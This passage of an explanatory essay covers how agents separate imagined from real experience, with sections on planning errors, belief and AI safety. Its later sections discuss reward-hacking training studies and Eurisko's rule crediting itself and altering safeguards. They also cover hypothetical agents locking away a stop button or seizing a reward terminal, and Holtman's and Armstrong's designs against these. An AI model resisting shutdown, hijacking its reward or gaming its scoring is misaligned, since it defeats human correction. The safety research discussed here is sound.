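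*A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), by Dijkstra and colleagues, looked for this mixed signal in brain scans of 26 people. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region on the underside of the brain, rose when people judged a pattern to be real, even when they were wrong. Activity in the anterior insula, which the researchers link to the decision itself, also rose when people judged a pattern to be real. Such scans can't establish that the fusiform signal causes the judgement, and the patterns were faint stripes, much simpler than most of what people imagine.

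A strength threshold takes little computation and needs no record of where a signal came from. But it would be a poor choice for a robot with a good video generator, whose imagined frames can be as sharp as those from its camera. Such a robot has to store the source of each frame because it can't work out the source from the picture.

### Values learned from states that do not exist

Even a perfect record of sources does not help if the agent ignores that record when learning. Dyna agents learn from imagined steps as well as real ones, but in the original version the model only repeated recorded transitions. A learned model can also produce impossible states, such as a robot halfway inside a wall.

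*Hallucinating Value* (Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when an agent imagines a state that cannot occur. The agent never visits that state, so experience never corrects its estimate of how good the state is, and the estimate may be little more than an accident of how the network extrapolates. If the agent imagines moving from a real state into the impossible one, it adjusts the value of the real state towards this arbitrary number, and the error enters the estimates that guide its behaviour.

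Suppose a doorway really leads to rewards worth 9, but the model sometimes imagines a state beyond it whose uncorrected value makes the doorway look worth 45. If the agent makes ten of these imagined updates for every real one, all with the same small step size, its estimate settles near (9 + 10 × 45) / 11, or about 42. The agent keeps going through the doorway and receiving only 9, but the imagined updates outnumber the real ones and keep the estimate high. This can happen even when the agent doesn't search for attractive errors, and such a search makes the problem worse.

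Jafferjee and colleagues compared four versions of Dyna. Three update the values of real states towards those of imagined states. The fourth runs the model backwards. It starts from a state the agent has visited, imagines what might have come before it, and updates the value of that imagined predecessor towards the value of the real state. If the predecessor is impossible, the agent has assigned a value to a state it will never reach. The experiments supported the hypothesis that updates towards imagined states harm the agent's performance. Aminmansour and colleagues (2024) develop the backward approach in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*.

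The direction of the update thus helps keep the values of impossible states from affecting those of real ones. This protection is incomplete when the agent stores its values in a neural network, because changing the value of an impossible state also shifts the values of real states that resemble it. *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas et al., 2020) describes another approach, which is to estimate how uncertain each prediction is and rely less on the doubtful ones. This requires the agent to detect where its model fails, but a network can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction about a state unlike any in its training data.

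In all these systems, the programmer can label every imagined transition without error. The label disappears when the agent updates a value, because the new number blends real and imagined experience. A reader can't tell from the 42 how much of it the agent ever received.

### When knowledge overrides the premise

Beliefs can also interfere with suppositions. An agent asked to suppose that all metals float and that iron is a metal should conclude that iron floats. If it answers "iron sinks", it has preserved its beliefs but failed to reason from the premises.

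People make this sort of error when they judge arguments. Participants in a study by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) judged whether conclusions followed logically from given premises. They accepted 71 per cent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but 10 per cent of those with unbelievable ones. For valid arguments, the figures were 89 and 56 per cent. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, first released in 2022) found that language models showed a similar pattern, reasoning more accurately when the logical answer agreed with what is true in the world.

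*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested language models on familiar tasks with changed rules. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten. The models could do some of the altered tasks, but much less well than the ordinary versions. A model may have scored low because it used the familiar rule, in which case belief leaked into supposition. But it may also have followed the new rule and made mistakes because it had less practice with it, which would not be a leak.

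A simpler test removes most of this ambiguity. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025) tests 24 models on a range of questions about belief. In one kind, the user states a belief and asks whether she holds it. The correct answer is yes, even if the belief is false. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2 per cent when the belief was true and 64.4 per cent when it was false. DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. The task requires no long chain of reasoning, so the models were apparently answering whether the belief was true instead of whether the user held it. Newer models have replaced both and may do better. Some of the errors may also come from training that rewards models for correcting users.

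In these tests, the user supplies the label by writing "suppose" or "I believe". A stored label is useless unless it controls which knowledge the system applies. *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* (Yamin et al., 2025) tested models on problems that required them to combine a counterfactual premise with facts learned in training. The models often relied on the learned facts alone. Simple further training on such problems, intended to make the models use the premise, often damaged their stored knowledge.

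### Training on text that nobody meant as fact

A language model learns from novels, satire and refutations as well as encyclopedias, so it may absorb as fact something that nobody meant as fact.

Slocum and colleagues show that invented documents can implant a false claim in a model so well that it resembles real knowledge. But those documents presented the claim as true, so a model that believed them had been deceived rather than confused about fiction. A model that took on content its training text only discussed would be clearer evidence of a failure to separate considering a claim from believing it.

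In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained models on invented documents that discussed whether Anthropic's Claude models reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting the way it is measured instead of doing the task. The documents contained no demonstrations of reward hacking. Models trained on documents that said Claude reward hacks became more inclined to behave in related ways, such as telling users what they want to hear. Ordinary training afterwards removed the most extreme behaviour. The documents presented their claims as true, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the same text would have had in a novel.

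Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) studied labels directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They trained a model on statements about which famous person a made-up name stood for, and on questions and answers about the same names. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags, and only the statements with the first tag agreed with the answers. They then trained the model on tagged statements about new names, without questions or answers. When asked about these names, the model relied more on statements that had carried the first tag.

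Because the tags were random strings, the model could only have learned their meaning from how useful the tagged statements had been. A network can therefore learn to absorb text differently depending on its source, even without a separate store designed for suppositions. But this model learned to do so from examples in which heeding the tag helped. A "fiction" heading may have no such effect if the model has rarely had to answer questions that distinguish the story from the facts. The same habit will also make the model absorb a falsehood more readily if it carries the tag of a source that has always been right.

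## Why planning finds the errors in a model

An agent can label every imagined state correctly and still expect too much from its plans. Suppose a delivery robot's model overrates some routes and underrates others by the same amount, so that it is right on average. The robot takes the route that looks best, and a route may look best because it is good or because the model overrates it. Overestimates therefore affect the robot's decisions more often than underestimates.

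### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) study this problem in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They show that a decision maker who follows such advice should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased (equal to the true value on average).

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Write v for a plan's true value and e for the agent's estimate of it. Let c be the plan the agent chooses, which has the highest estimate, and b the plan that is really best. Then

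e(c) − v(c) ≥ e(c) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b),

because v(b) is at least as large as v(c), and e(c) is at least as large as e(b). The true values alone determine which plan is b, so e(b) − v(b) averages zero. The agent's disappointment, e(c) − v(c), must therefore average zero or more.

To see how large it can be, suppose ten plans are all worth 0 and the agent estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Let F(x) be the chance that a single estimate falls below x. The highest of n estimates falls below x only if all of them do, which has probability F(x)ⁿ, so the highest estimate is on average

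∫ x · n · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(x) dx,

where f is the normal density.

| Plans compared | Average estimate of the best-looking plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans compared, but planners compare many. An agent that tried all 9,765,625 ten-step sequences possible with five actions would overrate its choice by about 5.3 standard deviations if the errors were independent. In practice the errors are correlated, because many sequences share most of their steps.

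Picking the plan with the highest estimate leads to less disappointment when the estimates share the same errors. Smith and Winkler mention ways of developing an oil field, whose estimates may all depend on the same guess about how much oil there is. They also consider two equally good plans, each of which the analyst is equally likely to overrate or underrate by a fixed amount. The chosen plan's estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time if the errors are independent, but only half the time if they are always the same, in which case the average disappointment is zero.

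Real differences between plans also reduce how much the agent overrates its choice. When three plans are worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.85 when all three are worth the same. Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper reported a larger reduction, to 0.22, because of an error in their simulation, which they corrected the following year (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

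If all the plans are equally good, an agent that chooses an overrated one expects too much but loses nothing. It can lose a great deal when it knows some plans better than others. If we add an eleventh plan that is worth 1 and that the agent estimates exactly, at least one of the ten worthless plans will look better in about 82 per cent of cases. The agent will then choose a worthless plan and give up a certain gain of 1.

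Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent expected before the analysis. If the true values of plans are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate's error has a standard deviation of s, the agent should multiply the estimate by 1 / (1 + s²). A plan with an estimate of 2 and an s of 3 then drops to 0.2, while a plan with an estimate of 1 and an s of 0.5 drops only to 0.8 and becomes the better choice. An agent that chooses by these corrected values is not disappointed on average, provided its prior expectations and its values of s are right.

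Ben-Haim objects that the agent has to get these distributions from somewhere. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's article and a similar one published a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This partly answers the objection, because a hierarchical analysis can estimate the spread of true values from the estimates themselves. If a hundred estimates vary no more than their errors alone would cause, the plans probably differ little and the agent should distrust all the high estimates. But the agent still has to know how large the errors are.

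Ben-Haim explores a rule that needs no prior probabilities. The agent sets r, the lowest value it will accept, and chooses the plan whose estimate leaves the most room for error before the true value falls below r. It measures this margin as (e − r) / s. If r is 0.5, the two plans above have margins of 0.5 and 1, so the agent chooses the plan with the lower estimate. If r is 0.9, the margins are about 0.37 and 0.2, so it chooses the plan with the higher estimate. The rule still requires figures for s, and someone has to choose r.

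### How errors grow along a rollout

Each step of a rollout starts from the state the model predicted at the previous step, so mistakes accumulate. If the model has a 2 per cent chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, a 50-step rollout is correct throughout with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. In 2026, Zidan and colleagues still listed compounding errors among the field's persistent challenges.

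When the model predicts quantities such as positions, the error in a long rollout depends largely on whether small deviations grow or shrink. If each step adds a new error of 1 mm and multiplies the existing error by 1.1, the prediction is off by about 1.16 m after 50 steps. If each step multiplies the existing error by 0.9 instead, the total never exceeds 1 cm. An agent can therefore trust long rollouts of a ball settling into a bowl but not of a ball balanced on a ridge.

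The simulation lemma limits how far such errors can distort the value of a plan. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in their work on *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). In a common form, it assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that every reward lies between 0 and R, and that the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. For every state and action, the model's predicted reward must be within ε of the true one. The model and the world must also differ by at most d in the probability they give to any set of next states. Then, for any fixed rule for choosing actions, the value calculated with the model differs from the real value by at most

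ε / (1 − γ) + γ·d·R / (1 − γ)².

The second term contains a square because a wrong transition can happen at any step and affect all the rewards that follow. If γ is 0.98, R is 1, d is 0.02 and the model predicts rewards exactly, the limit is 49. No plan can be worth more than 50, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing, even though the model is 98 per cent accurate at each step. Reducing d to 0.001 lowers the limit to about 2.5. An agent that picks the rule with the highest value in its model can lose up to twice the limit, because the model's value may be too low for the best rule and too high for the chosen one.

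The hardest condition to meet is that the errors must be small for every state and action. Researchers usually measure a model's average error on recorded experience. If they train a driving model on recordings of cars that stay on the road, it may predict driving on the road almost perfectly. Its measured error will then be tiny, because the recordings don't test its predictions about the ditch beside the road. If the model wrongly predicts that a car can drive faster along the ditch than on the road, a planner that minimizes travel time will choose the ditch.

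### Policies that exploit a learned model

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber observed this kind of failure in 2018, in a paper also called *World Models*. Their agent had to survive in a version of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. It practised entirely inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. Some agents found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from ever shooting. If a fireball started to form, the agent's movements made it disappear.

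Ha and Schmidhuber controlled the randomness of the imagined game with a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the imagined game but only 193 in the real one, slightly fewer than the 210 expected from random moves. At 1.15, it survived for 918 steps in the imagined game and 1,092 in the real one. The extra randomness made the model's faults harder to exploit, so the agent had to learn to dodge. At 1.3, its real survival time fell to 753 steps. Nobody could have chosen the best temperature from the imagined scores, because they were highest at 0.1, where the agent did worst in the real game.

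### Imagined targets that the agent cannot reach

Some planners imagine a target state before working out how to reach it. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, examine what happens when the agent can't reach that state. In one of their test games, the agent has to cross a field of lava traps, collect a sword and a shield, and then fight a monster. The generator that proposes targets sometimes produces impossible states, such as a field with no agent in it. It also produces possible states that the agent can't reach from its present one. For example, the agent can't drop an item once it has picked it up, but an agent that has the sword may still aim for a state in which it doesn't have it.

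In one tested agent, about 3 per cent of the generated targets were impossible and about 5 per cent were possible but out of reach. Even at these low rates, an agent that compared 20 independent targets at each decision would have at least one unreachable target among them about 81 per cent of the time. Such a target can easily look best, because the agent never reaches it and so never corrects its estimate of how good that state is. The danger is greater for an agent that plans a chain of subgoals, because a single unreachable subgoal makes the whole chain useless.

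Zhao and colleagues added a second network, an evaluator, which estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a target. When the agent moves from one state to another, the evaluator adjusts its estimate for the old state towards one more than its estimate for the new state. It counts the distance as zero if the agent has reached the target, and as infinite if the episode has ended before the agent reaches it. The estimate for an unreachable target keeps rising because the distance is never counted as zero. The evaluator gives a probability for each number of steps, so it can handle both distant targets and those one step away.

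An evaluator trained only on targets the agent had reached would have no examples of unreachable ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore took half of the training targets from the same episode, a quarter from the agent's whole record of the same task, and a quarter from the generator. The evaluator can learn from targets in other episodes that an agent with only a sword will never be in a state with only a shield. It sees impossible states in the targets from the generator.

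With the evaluator, agents pursued unreachable targets significantly less often and performed better on boards they had not trained on. A Dyna agent also improved when it did not learn from imagined next states that the evaluator classified as unreachable in one step. The researchers used small grid worlds because they could compute the correct answers there, so the results do not show how well an evaluator would work in a complicated environment. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the same approach and describes the evaluator as a firewall.

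The agent has to run the evaluator on every target, and after rejecting one it must generate another or explore at random. If the evaluator wrongly rejects a safe target, the agent may choose a riskier one. The evaluator can also miss unreachable targets. If it catches 95 per cent of them, then with 20 candidates and the rates above, it accepts at least one in about 8 per cent of decisions, down from 81 per cent. But this calculation assumes that the evaluator is no more likely to miss a target that looks attractive, which may be false if both networks learned from the same experience.

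### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short. At a 2 per cent error rate per step, about 90 per cent of five-step rollouts contain no errors. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner and colleagues (2019) trained agents on short rollouts that started from states the agents had visited in the real environment. For a simulated hopping robot, returns in the model closely tracked those in the real environment, which suggests that the robot was hardly exploiting the model.

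Short rollouts make the agent more dependent on its estimates of the rewards that come after a rollout ends, and a planner can exploit errors in those estimates even when its model has none. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims and colleagues (2024) took existing methods for learning from fixed recordings and replaced the learned model with a perfect one. The methods failed completely. Some states occurred only at the end of rollouts, so the agent used their values without ever updating them, and overestimates spread from these states to the rest. With a learned model, the usual penalties for uncertainty had discouraged the agent from going near such states, but a perfect model has no uncertainty to penalize.

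An agent can also train an ensemble, a group of models that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach et al., 2018) found that policies tended to exploit regions where the model had too little data, and used an ensemble to make this harder. If five models have independent errors, averaging their estimates reduces the optimizer's curse for ten plans from 1.54 to 0.69. But models that learn from the same data share some errors. If they share half the variance of their errors, the curse falls only to 1.19, and adding more models can't bring it below 1.09. Training five models also takes about five times as much computation as training one.

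A third approach makes the agent avoid what it doesn't know. *MOPO* (Yu and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty from each imagined reward in proportion to the model's uncertainty. The paper proves that a plan's real score is at least as high as its penalised score if the uncertainty measure is never smaller than the model's true error. Its experiments use a measure based on an ensemble of networks, which isn't guaranteed to meet this condition. Penalties also discourage the agent from unfamiliar actions that would have worked well.

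Caution may be less necessary than it seemed. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*, trained a policy to do well on average across many plausible models and let it adapt to what it observed. The policy generally matched or beat leading cautious methods on standard benchmarks, with rollouts of several hundred steps, though those benchmarks are simulations, where mistakes do no real harm.

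Replanning after each observation removes the error accumulated in the agent's picture of the present state. Agima, for example, solved far fewer Sokoban puzzles when it had to make ten moves between real observations instead of three. However, replanning does not by itself correct the model, so the agent may again choose a plan that the model overrates. The agent must also search again each time, and it cannot undo a push that has already made the puzzle unsolvable.

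Penalties and adjusted estimates work only if the agent knows where its model is unreliable, and choosing the highest-scoring plan can favour plans whose error the agent underestimates. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans, all with a true value of 0. For 990 of them, the error in the estimated value has a standard deviation of 1, and the agent knows this. The other ten lie in a blind spot, where the standard deviation is 5 but the agent takes it to be 1. The agent is right about its uncertainty for 99 per cent of the plans, yet it chooses one from the blind spot about 95 per cent of the time. A penalty based on the agent's estimate of its uncertainty makes no difference, because it lowers every score by the same amount.

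Uncertainty estimates that are reliable over all plans can therefore be badly wrong for the plans an agent chooses. To detect this, researchers have to compare predictions with outcomes for the chosen plans alone. An agent can get a less biased forecast by using a second model, which played no part in the choice, to value the chosen plan. In the ten-plan example, an unbiased second model with independent errors would value the chosen plan at 0 on average instead of 1.54. This would correct the bias in the forecast, but the agent may still have chosen the wrong plan.

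### Wishful belief

The agents above expect too much, but not because of wishful thinking. A wishful agent would count the value of an outcome twice, once as the payoff and again in the probability. Suppose it can take 20 points for certain or search for a prize worth 100 points that it has a 10 per cent chance of finding. The search is worth 10 points on average. If the size of the prize makes the agent raise its estimate of that chance to 30 per cent, the search appears to be worth 30 points, and the agent gives up a certain 20 points for an average of 10.

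Wanting something to be true can be evidence that it is, when the desire is connected to the fact. A woman who likes milk may expect to find some in her fridge because she usually buys what she likes, but her liking for sunshine isn't evidence about tomorrow's weather.

Yudkowsky asks in his 2001 design whether a subgoal might "promote" its own probability. An agent might believe that subgoal A has a 90 per cent chance of leading to its parent goal. If the agent changed the number in its memory to 100 per cent, it would devote more time and resources to A. This would help achieve A but take resources from other subgoals, and A matters only because it serves the parent goal. Yudkowsky argues that once the agent looks far enough ahead to see this, the change stops being desirable. The change is not even tempting, because subgoals cannot act for themselves. A higher-level process chooses every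 action, including changes to the agent, by how well that action is likely to serve the supergoals.

Suppose a robot can reach a customer over a bridge, which is open with probability 0.6, or by a ferry, which runs with probability 0.8. If it changed its figure for the bridge to 1, it would take the bridge, and by its present figures it would then arrive only 60 per cent of the time. It therefore leaves the figure alone. More generally, let p be the agent's present probabilities, a(p) the best action according to p, and U(a, p) the expected value of an action a according to p. An agent that switched to other probabilities q would choose a(q), but

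U(a(q), p) ≤ U(a(p), p),

because a(p) is the best action according to p. By the agent's present lights, it can never gain by changing its beliefs in order to change its actions.

This supports Yudkowsky's claim, but the proof needs more than a long planning horizon. The agent must judge the change by its present probabilities. If the robot instead used the new figure to predict how well it would do, it would expect to succeed every time. The agent's goals must also be about the world, not the numbers that represent it. Yudkowsky warns that an agent trying to achieve "the content of concept G0025" could succeed by rewriting the concept. Finally, beliefs must affect results only through the actions the agent chooses. This condition fails for a nervous speaker who would speak better if she felt sure of success, so she has a reason to be overconfident.

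An agent that looks far ahead also relies on its model to predict the effects of changing itself. If the model wrongly predicts that some change would help, a planner that compares many possible changes is likely to find that change. Yudkowsky's safeguard bans any action that explicitly modifies the goal system while the agent cannot predict the consequences. The ban loosens only as the agent's predictions improve, so it too depends on the agent knowing how good its predictions are.

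Yudkowsky's argument covers only changes that the planner decides to make. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, invented its own rules of thumb and scored each one for its worth. One of the first rules reached nearly the maximum score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program produced a valuable new conjecture. Because the rules could alter all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards, Lenat finally protected a small part of the code from them. Yudkowsky attributes the failure to the program's low intelligence, and expects a moderately mature AI to recognise such consequences as bad. But Eurisko's scoring procedure rewarded the rule without the program ever having to expect any benefit from the false credit.

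### Thoughts selected by reward

Yudkowsky holds that an AI would feel no pressure to overestimate its own intelligence, even if an honest estimate were inconvenient. He says humans are different because the anticipation of pain and pleasure controls them. This difference may not last if Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI, is right.

In the introduction to his *Valence series*, Byrnes proposes that the brain attaches a signal, which he calls valence, to each thought. If someone thinks "I could open the window right now" and the signal is positive, the thought stays and may lead her to get up. If it is negative, the brain discards the thought. This is a sensible way to choose actions, but *Valence & Beliefs*, the third post in the series, describes two ways the same signal can also affect factual beliefs. It influences which thoughts survive, which Byrnes links to motivated reasoning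 and confirmation bias. It is also one of the inputs the brain uses to build its model of the world.

Selecting thoughts in this way can distort a belief even if the person weighs each thought correctly. Suppose someone wonders whether her business will succeed, and she has twelve independent considerations, six for and six against, each of which would double the odds in its direction. If she weighs them all, the odds stay even. If half of the unwelcome ones slip from her mind, she weighs six against three, and the odds rise to 8 to 1 in favour of success. She could correct for this if she knew how many unwelcome thoughts she had dropped, but she doesn't know because they are no longer in her mind.

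One reader's comment in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* suggests that thoughts compete for attention according to their probability of being right multiplied by their value if right. A thought with a 5 per cent chance of being right and a value of 100 would then beat one with a 95 per cent chance and a value of 2. This might be a reasonable way to decide which opportunities to investigate, but it leads to wishful thinking if a person assumes that a thought is likely because it holds her attention. The commenter expects value to dominate most on abstract questions, where feedback is rare.

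There must be limits to how far reward can shape belief. *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* points out that if reward controlled beliefs completely, people could train themselves to believe that they had paid their taxes, and no letter from the tax office could convince them otherwise. The post speculates that reward may have only a slight influence, enough to teach someone not to open her budgeting program but not enough to persuade her that her taxes are in order.

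Simon and Read explain motivated reasoning without selection by reward. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, they treat it as a by-product of the mind's search for coherence, in which connected beliefs, feelings and goals adjust until they fit together. This usually works well, but goes wrong when some of them are mistaken or carry too much weight. If they are right, an agent could reason wishfully even if reward never acted on individual thoughts. A reader commenting on Byrnes's post also doubts that a bias towards the positive is fundamental. So far, the reward and coherence accounts are competing explanations of human behaviour, and neither shows how strong the effect would be in a machine.

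Byrnes expects future AI systems to have motivated reasoning too, though he adds that "maybe it doesn't matter too much". His account is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns what an agent would choose after considering the consequences. An agent with limited computing power cannot consider everything, so it has to select what to think about. If it selects thoughts by how much they might improve its decisions, it will look at the unpaid taxes early, while it can still avoid the penalty. If it selects them by their immediate reward, it may drop the subject before its planning reaches the penalty.

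## Acting on a model known to be false

People sometimes deliberately act on falsehoods they don't believe, unlike wishful thinkers, who have come to believe theirs. Suppose a builder is deciding whether to start a project that needs three subcontractors, each of whom says his part will cost between $10,000 and $14,000. She plans as though each will charge $14,000, finds that the total of $42,000 exceeds her budget of $40,000, and puts the project off. She doesn't believe the project would cost that much. If she had to bet on the total, she would guess about $36,000.

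*Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) calls this accepting a proposition in a context, and distinguishes it from belief, mere supposition and mere pretence. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz, 2022) reports the builder example, without these figures, and Bratman's contrasts between acceptance and belief. Beliefs aim at truth, should fit together and stay the same across contexts, and normally can't be chosen. A person can choose what to accept for practical reasons, and her choice can vary with the context.

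Acceptance also commits a person to acting on what they accept. The student who pretended there was a burglar made sure her emergency call did not go through, whereas the builder actually turns the subcontractors away. Lennertz points out that he can imagine that gravity doesn't apply to him but can't accept it, because he would then have to reason and act as if it didn't.

Cohen (1992), in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what its members believe or what they accept. Frankish (2004), in *The premising machine*, starts from Cohen's definition of acceptance as a policy of using a proposition as a premise when deciding what to do or think. A lawyer can accept, in this sense, that her client is innocent while believing he is guilty. *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* argues that acceptance nevertheless rests on belief and is a kind of belief.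 The builder's policy does rest on beliefs, including her beliefs about the price ranges, but a final bill of $36,000 would not show that she was wrong to plan for more.

Her policy can still make her give up a project that would probably stay within budget. If each price is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, independently of the others, the total has only about a 2 per cent chance of exceeding $40,000. Giving up the project makes sense if going over budget would bankrupt her, but not if a bank would lend her the difference.

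Accepting different things at different times can also lead someone to turn down a guaranteed profit. Lennertz discusses a case from the philosopher Adam Elga in which someone's confidence in rain is spread between 10 and 80 per cent. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. A second pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. If she accepts 80 per cent for the first bet, its expected value is −$5 and she declines. If she then accepts 10 per cent for the second, its expected value is −$7.50 and she declines that too.

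### The learning world and the planning world

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) proposes building machines that plan with a deliberately false model. He is concerned with hypothetical AI systems that match or exceed people at general problem solving. The main danger he considers is that people give such a system the wrong goal, so he wants them to be able to stop or correct it without resistance.

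Holtman uses two causal diagrams, in which arrows show what influences what, to describe an agent. One diagram shows the learning world, which is the world the agent is really in. The current state of the environment and the agent's action determine the next state, and the agent records its observations at each step. From this record, a learning system produces a function L, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. If S is the environment's real behavior, the system has learned well when L ≈ S.

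The planning world exists only in the agent's computer, which can construct a new one at every step. It starts from the present state and uses L in place of S. It also contains a reward for each step, and the best policy, written π*, is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. The rule connecting the two worlds is

π(o, s) = π*(s).

An agent with record o in state s takes the same action in the real world that the best policy would take in the planning world.

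An agent whose planning world is as accurate as it can make it is doing ordinary planning. Holtman's counterfactual planners use a planning world that is deliberately inaccurate. His simplest example plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, even though it will keep acting indefinitely, so it never works to gain capabilities that would take longer than that to become useful.

### The stop button

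Holtman constructs a stop button as follows:

1. The learning world includes an operating mode, which is either "go" or "stop".
2. Pressing the button switches the mode to "stop", and it stays there.
3. In "stop" mode, the controller sends out the action "do nothing", whatever the planner recommends.
4. The planning world has no operating mode. Someone may press the button there, but the imagined agent carries on as before.

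Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points an hour over a ten-hour day, and there is an even chance that someone will press its stop button after the first hour. The robot can start work at once or spend the first hour locking the button away.

| Action | Score if the planning world includes the button's effect | Score if it leaves the effect out |
|---|---|---|
| Start work at once | 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55 | 100 |
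| Lock the button away, then work | 90 | 90 |

The robot would lock the button away if its planning world were accurate. It starts work instead, because in the false planning world locking the button away would take an hour and gain nothing. It calculates that it will earn 100 points but will actually earn 55 on average, so its owner needs a different model to predict how many parcels it will deliver.

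Holtman uses the same construction to stop an agent after a set time, or when the expected score of its best plan exceeds a limit. An unusually high expected score may mean that the agent has found a way to gain a great deal of power. The planning world leaves out this stopping rule too, so the agent has no direct reason to keep its score below the limit.

A similar change protects a terminal through which people can replace the agent's reward function. Suppose the present function counts paperclips, and the agent can either make 10 of them or type in a new function that awards 10^10000 points per step. An agent that plans accurately will type in the new function, and would fight people for the terminal even with a 1 per cent chance of winning. Holtman's change is to score every future step in the planning world by the present function, so that an agent that types in a new one makes 10 fewer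 paperclips and gains nothing in return.

Holtman calls an agent indifferent to a variable if its expected score would stay the same whatever mechanism set that variable. If the agent's actions can affect the variable, the agent is indifferent to it whenever no path of arrows runs from those actions through the variable to a reward. The designer therefore makes an agent indifferent to a variable by removing or rerouting such paths in the planning world.

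### Answering as if nobody will read the answer

An AI that only answers questions, often called an oracle, can still change the world through its answers. If it predicts that a company will fail, investors may leave and cause the failure. An oracle rewarded for accuracy could therefore choose an answer that makes itself true.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a counterfactual oracle to prevent this. Occasionally, an "erasure" hides its answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. When there is no erasure, the oracle receives zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. If F is the quantity it has to predict and o is its answer, its reward is

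R = I · S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a score that is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. (This S is unrelated to Holtman's.) The oracle does best by giving the expected value of F in the case where nobody reads its answer, and in that case the answer can't influence F.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. A company that would have earned 6 with no published forecast earned 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of the forecast when one was published. A published forecast of 6 therefore led to a profit of 7.8. Only a published forecast of 10.5 would have been exactly right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, and publishing it would have raised the profit by 75 per cent. The counterfactual oracle learned to forecast 6, so its error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its published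 forecasts remained wrong.

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adds that the design doesn't need a reward. A program that only predicts the next item in a sequence can be counterfactual in the same way.

For this to work, some answers must actually be erased. An oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if doctors test the treatment even when nobody has seen the oracle's answer. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against putting an erased question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Companies that run separate oracles could cause the same problem without knowing it, because one company's answers stay public while another's are erased.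 The oracle must also be unable to manipulate the automatic system that scores it, and must optimize only its reward for the present question.

Holtman moves the erasures into the planning world, where people always see a blank screen. The real oracle can then show every answer, but its record contains no examples of how people respond to a blank screen. Holtman regards Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures as a kind of exploration that supplies such examples. He also suggests using occasions when people read the answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would have.

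### Whether the planning world can be built from a learned model

Leaving out the stop button looks easy. L predicts how the environment responds to actions, and the stop rule only determines which actions the controller sends, so the designer can omit the rule without editing L. This would not work if the button cut power to the motors, because that effect would be part of the environment. An accurate L would include it, and the robot would again have a reason to lock the button away.

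Even the effect of a software button can get into L. After someone presses it, the record contains only the action "do nothing", so it doesn't show how the wheels would have responded to a command. The data fit equally well with a model in which the wheels still obey commands but received none and a model in which the wheels cannot turn after the press. A planner using the second model will protect itself from being stopped.

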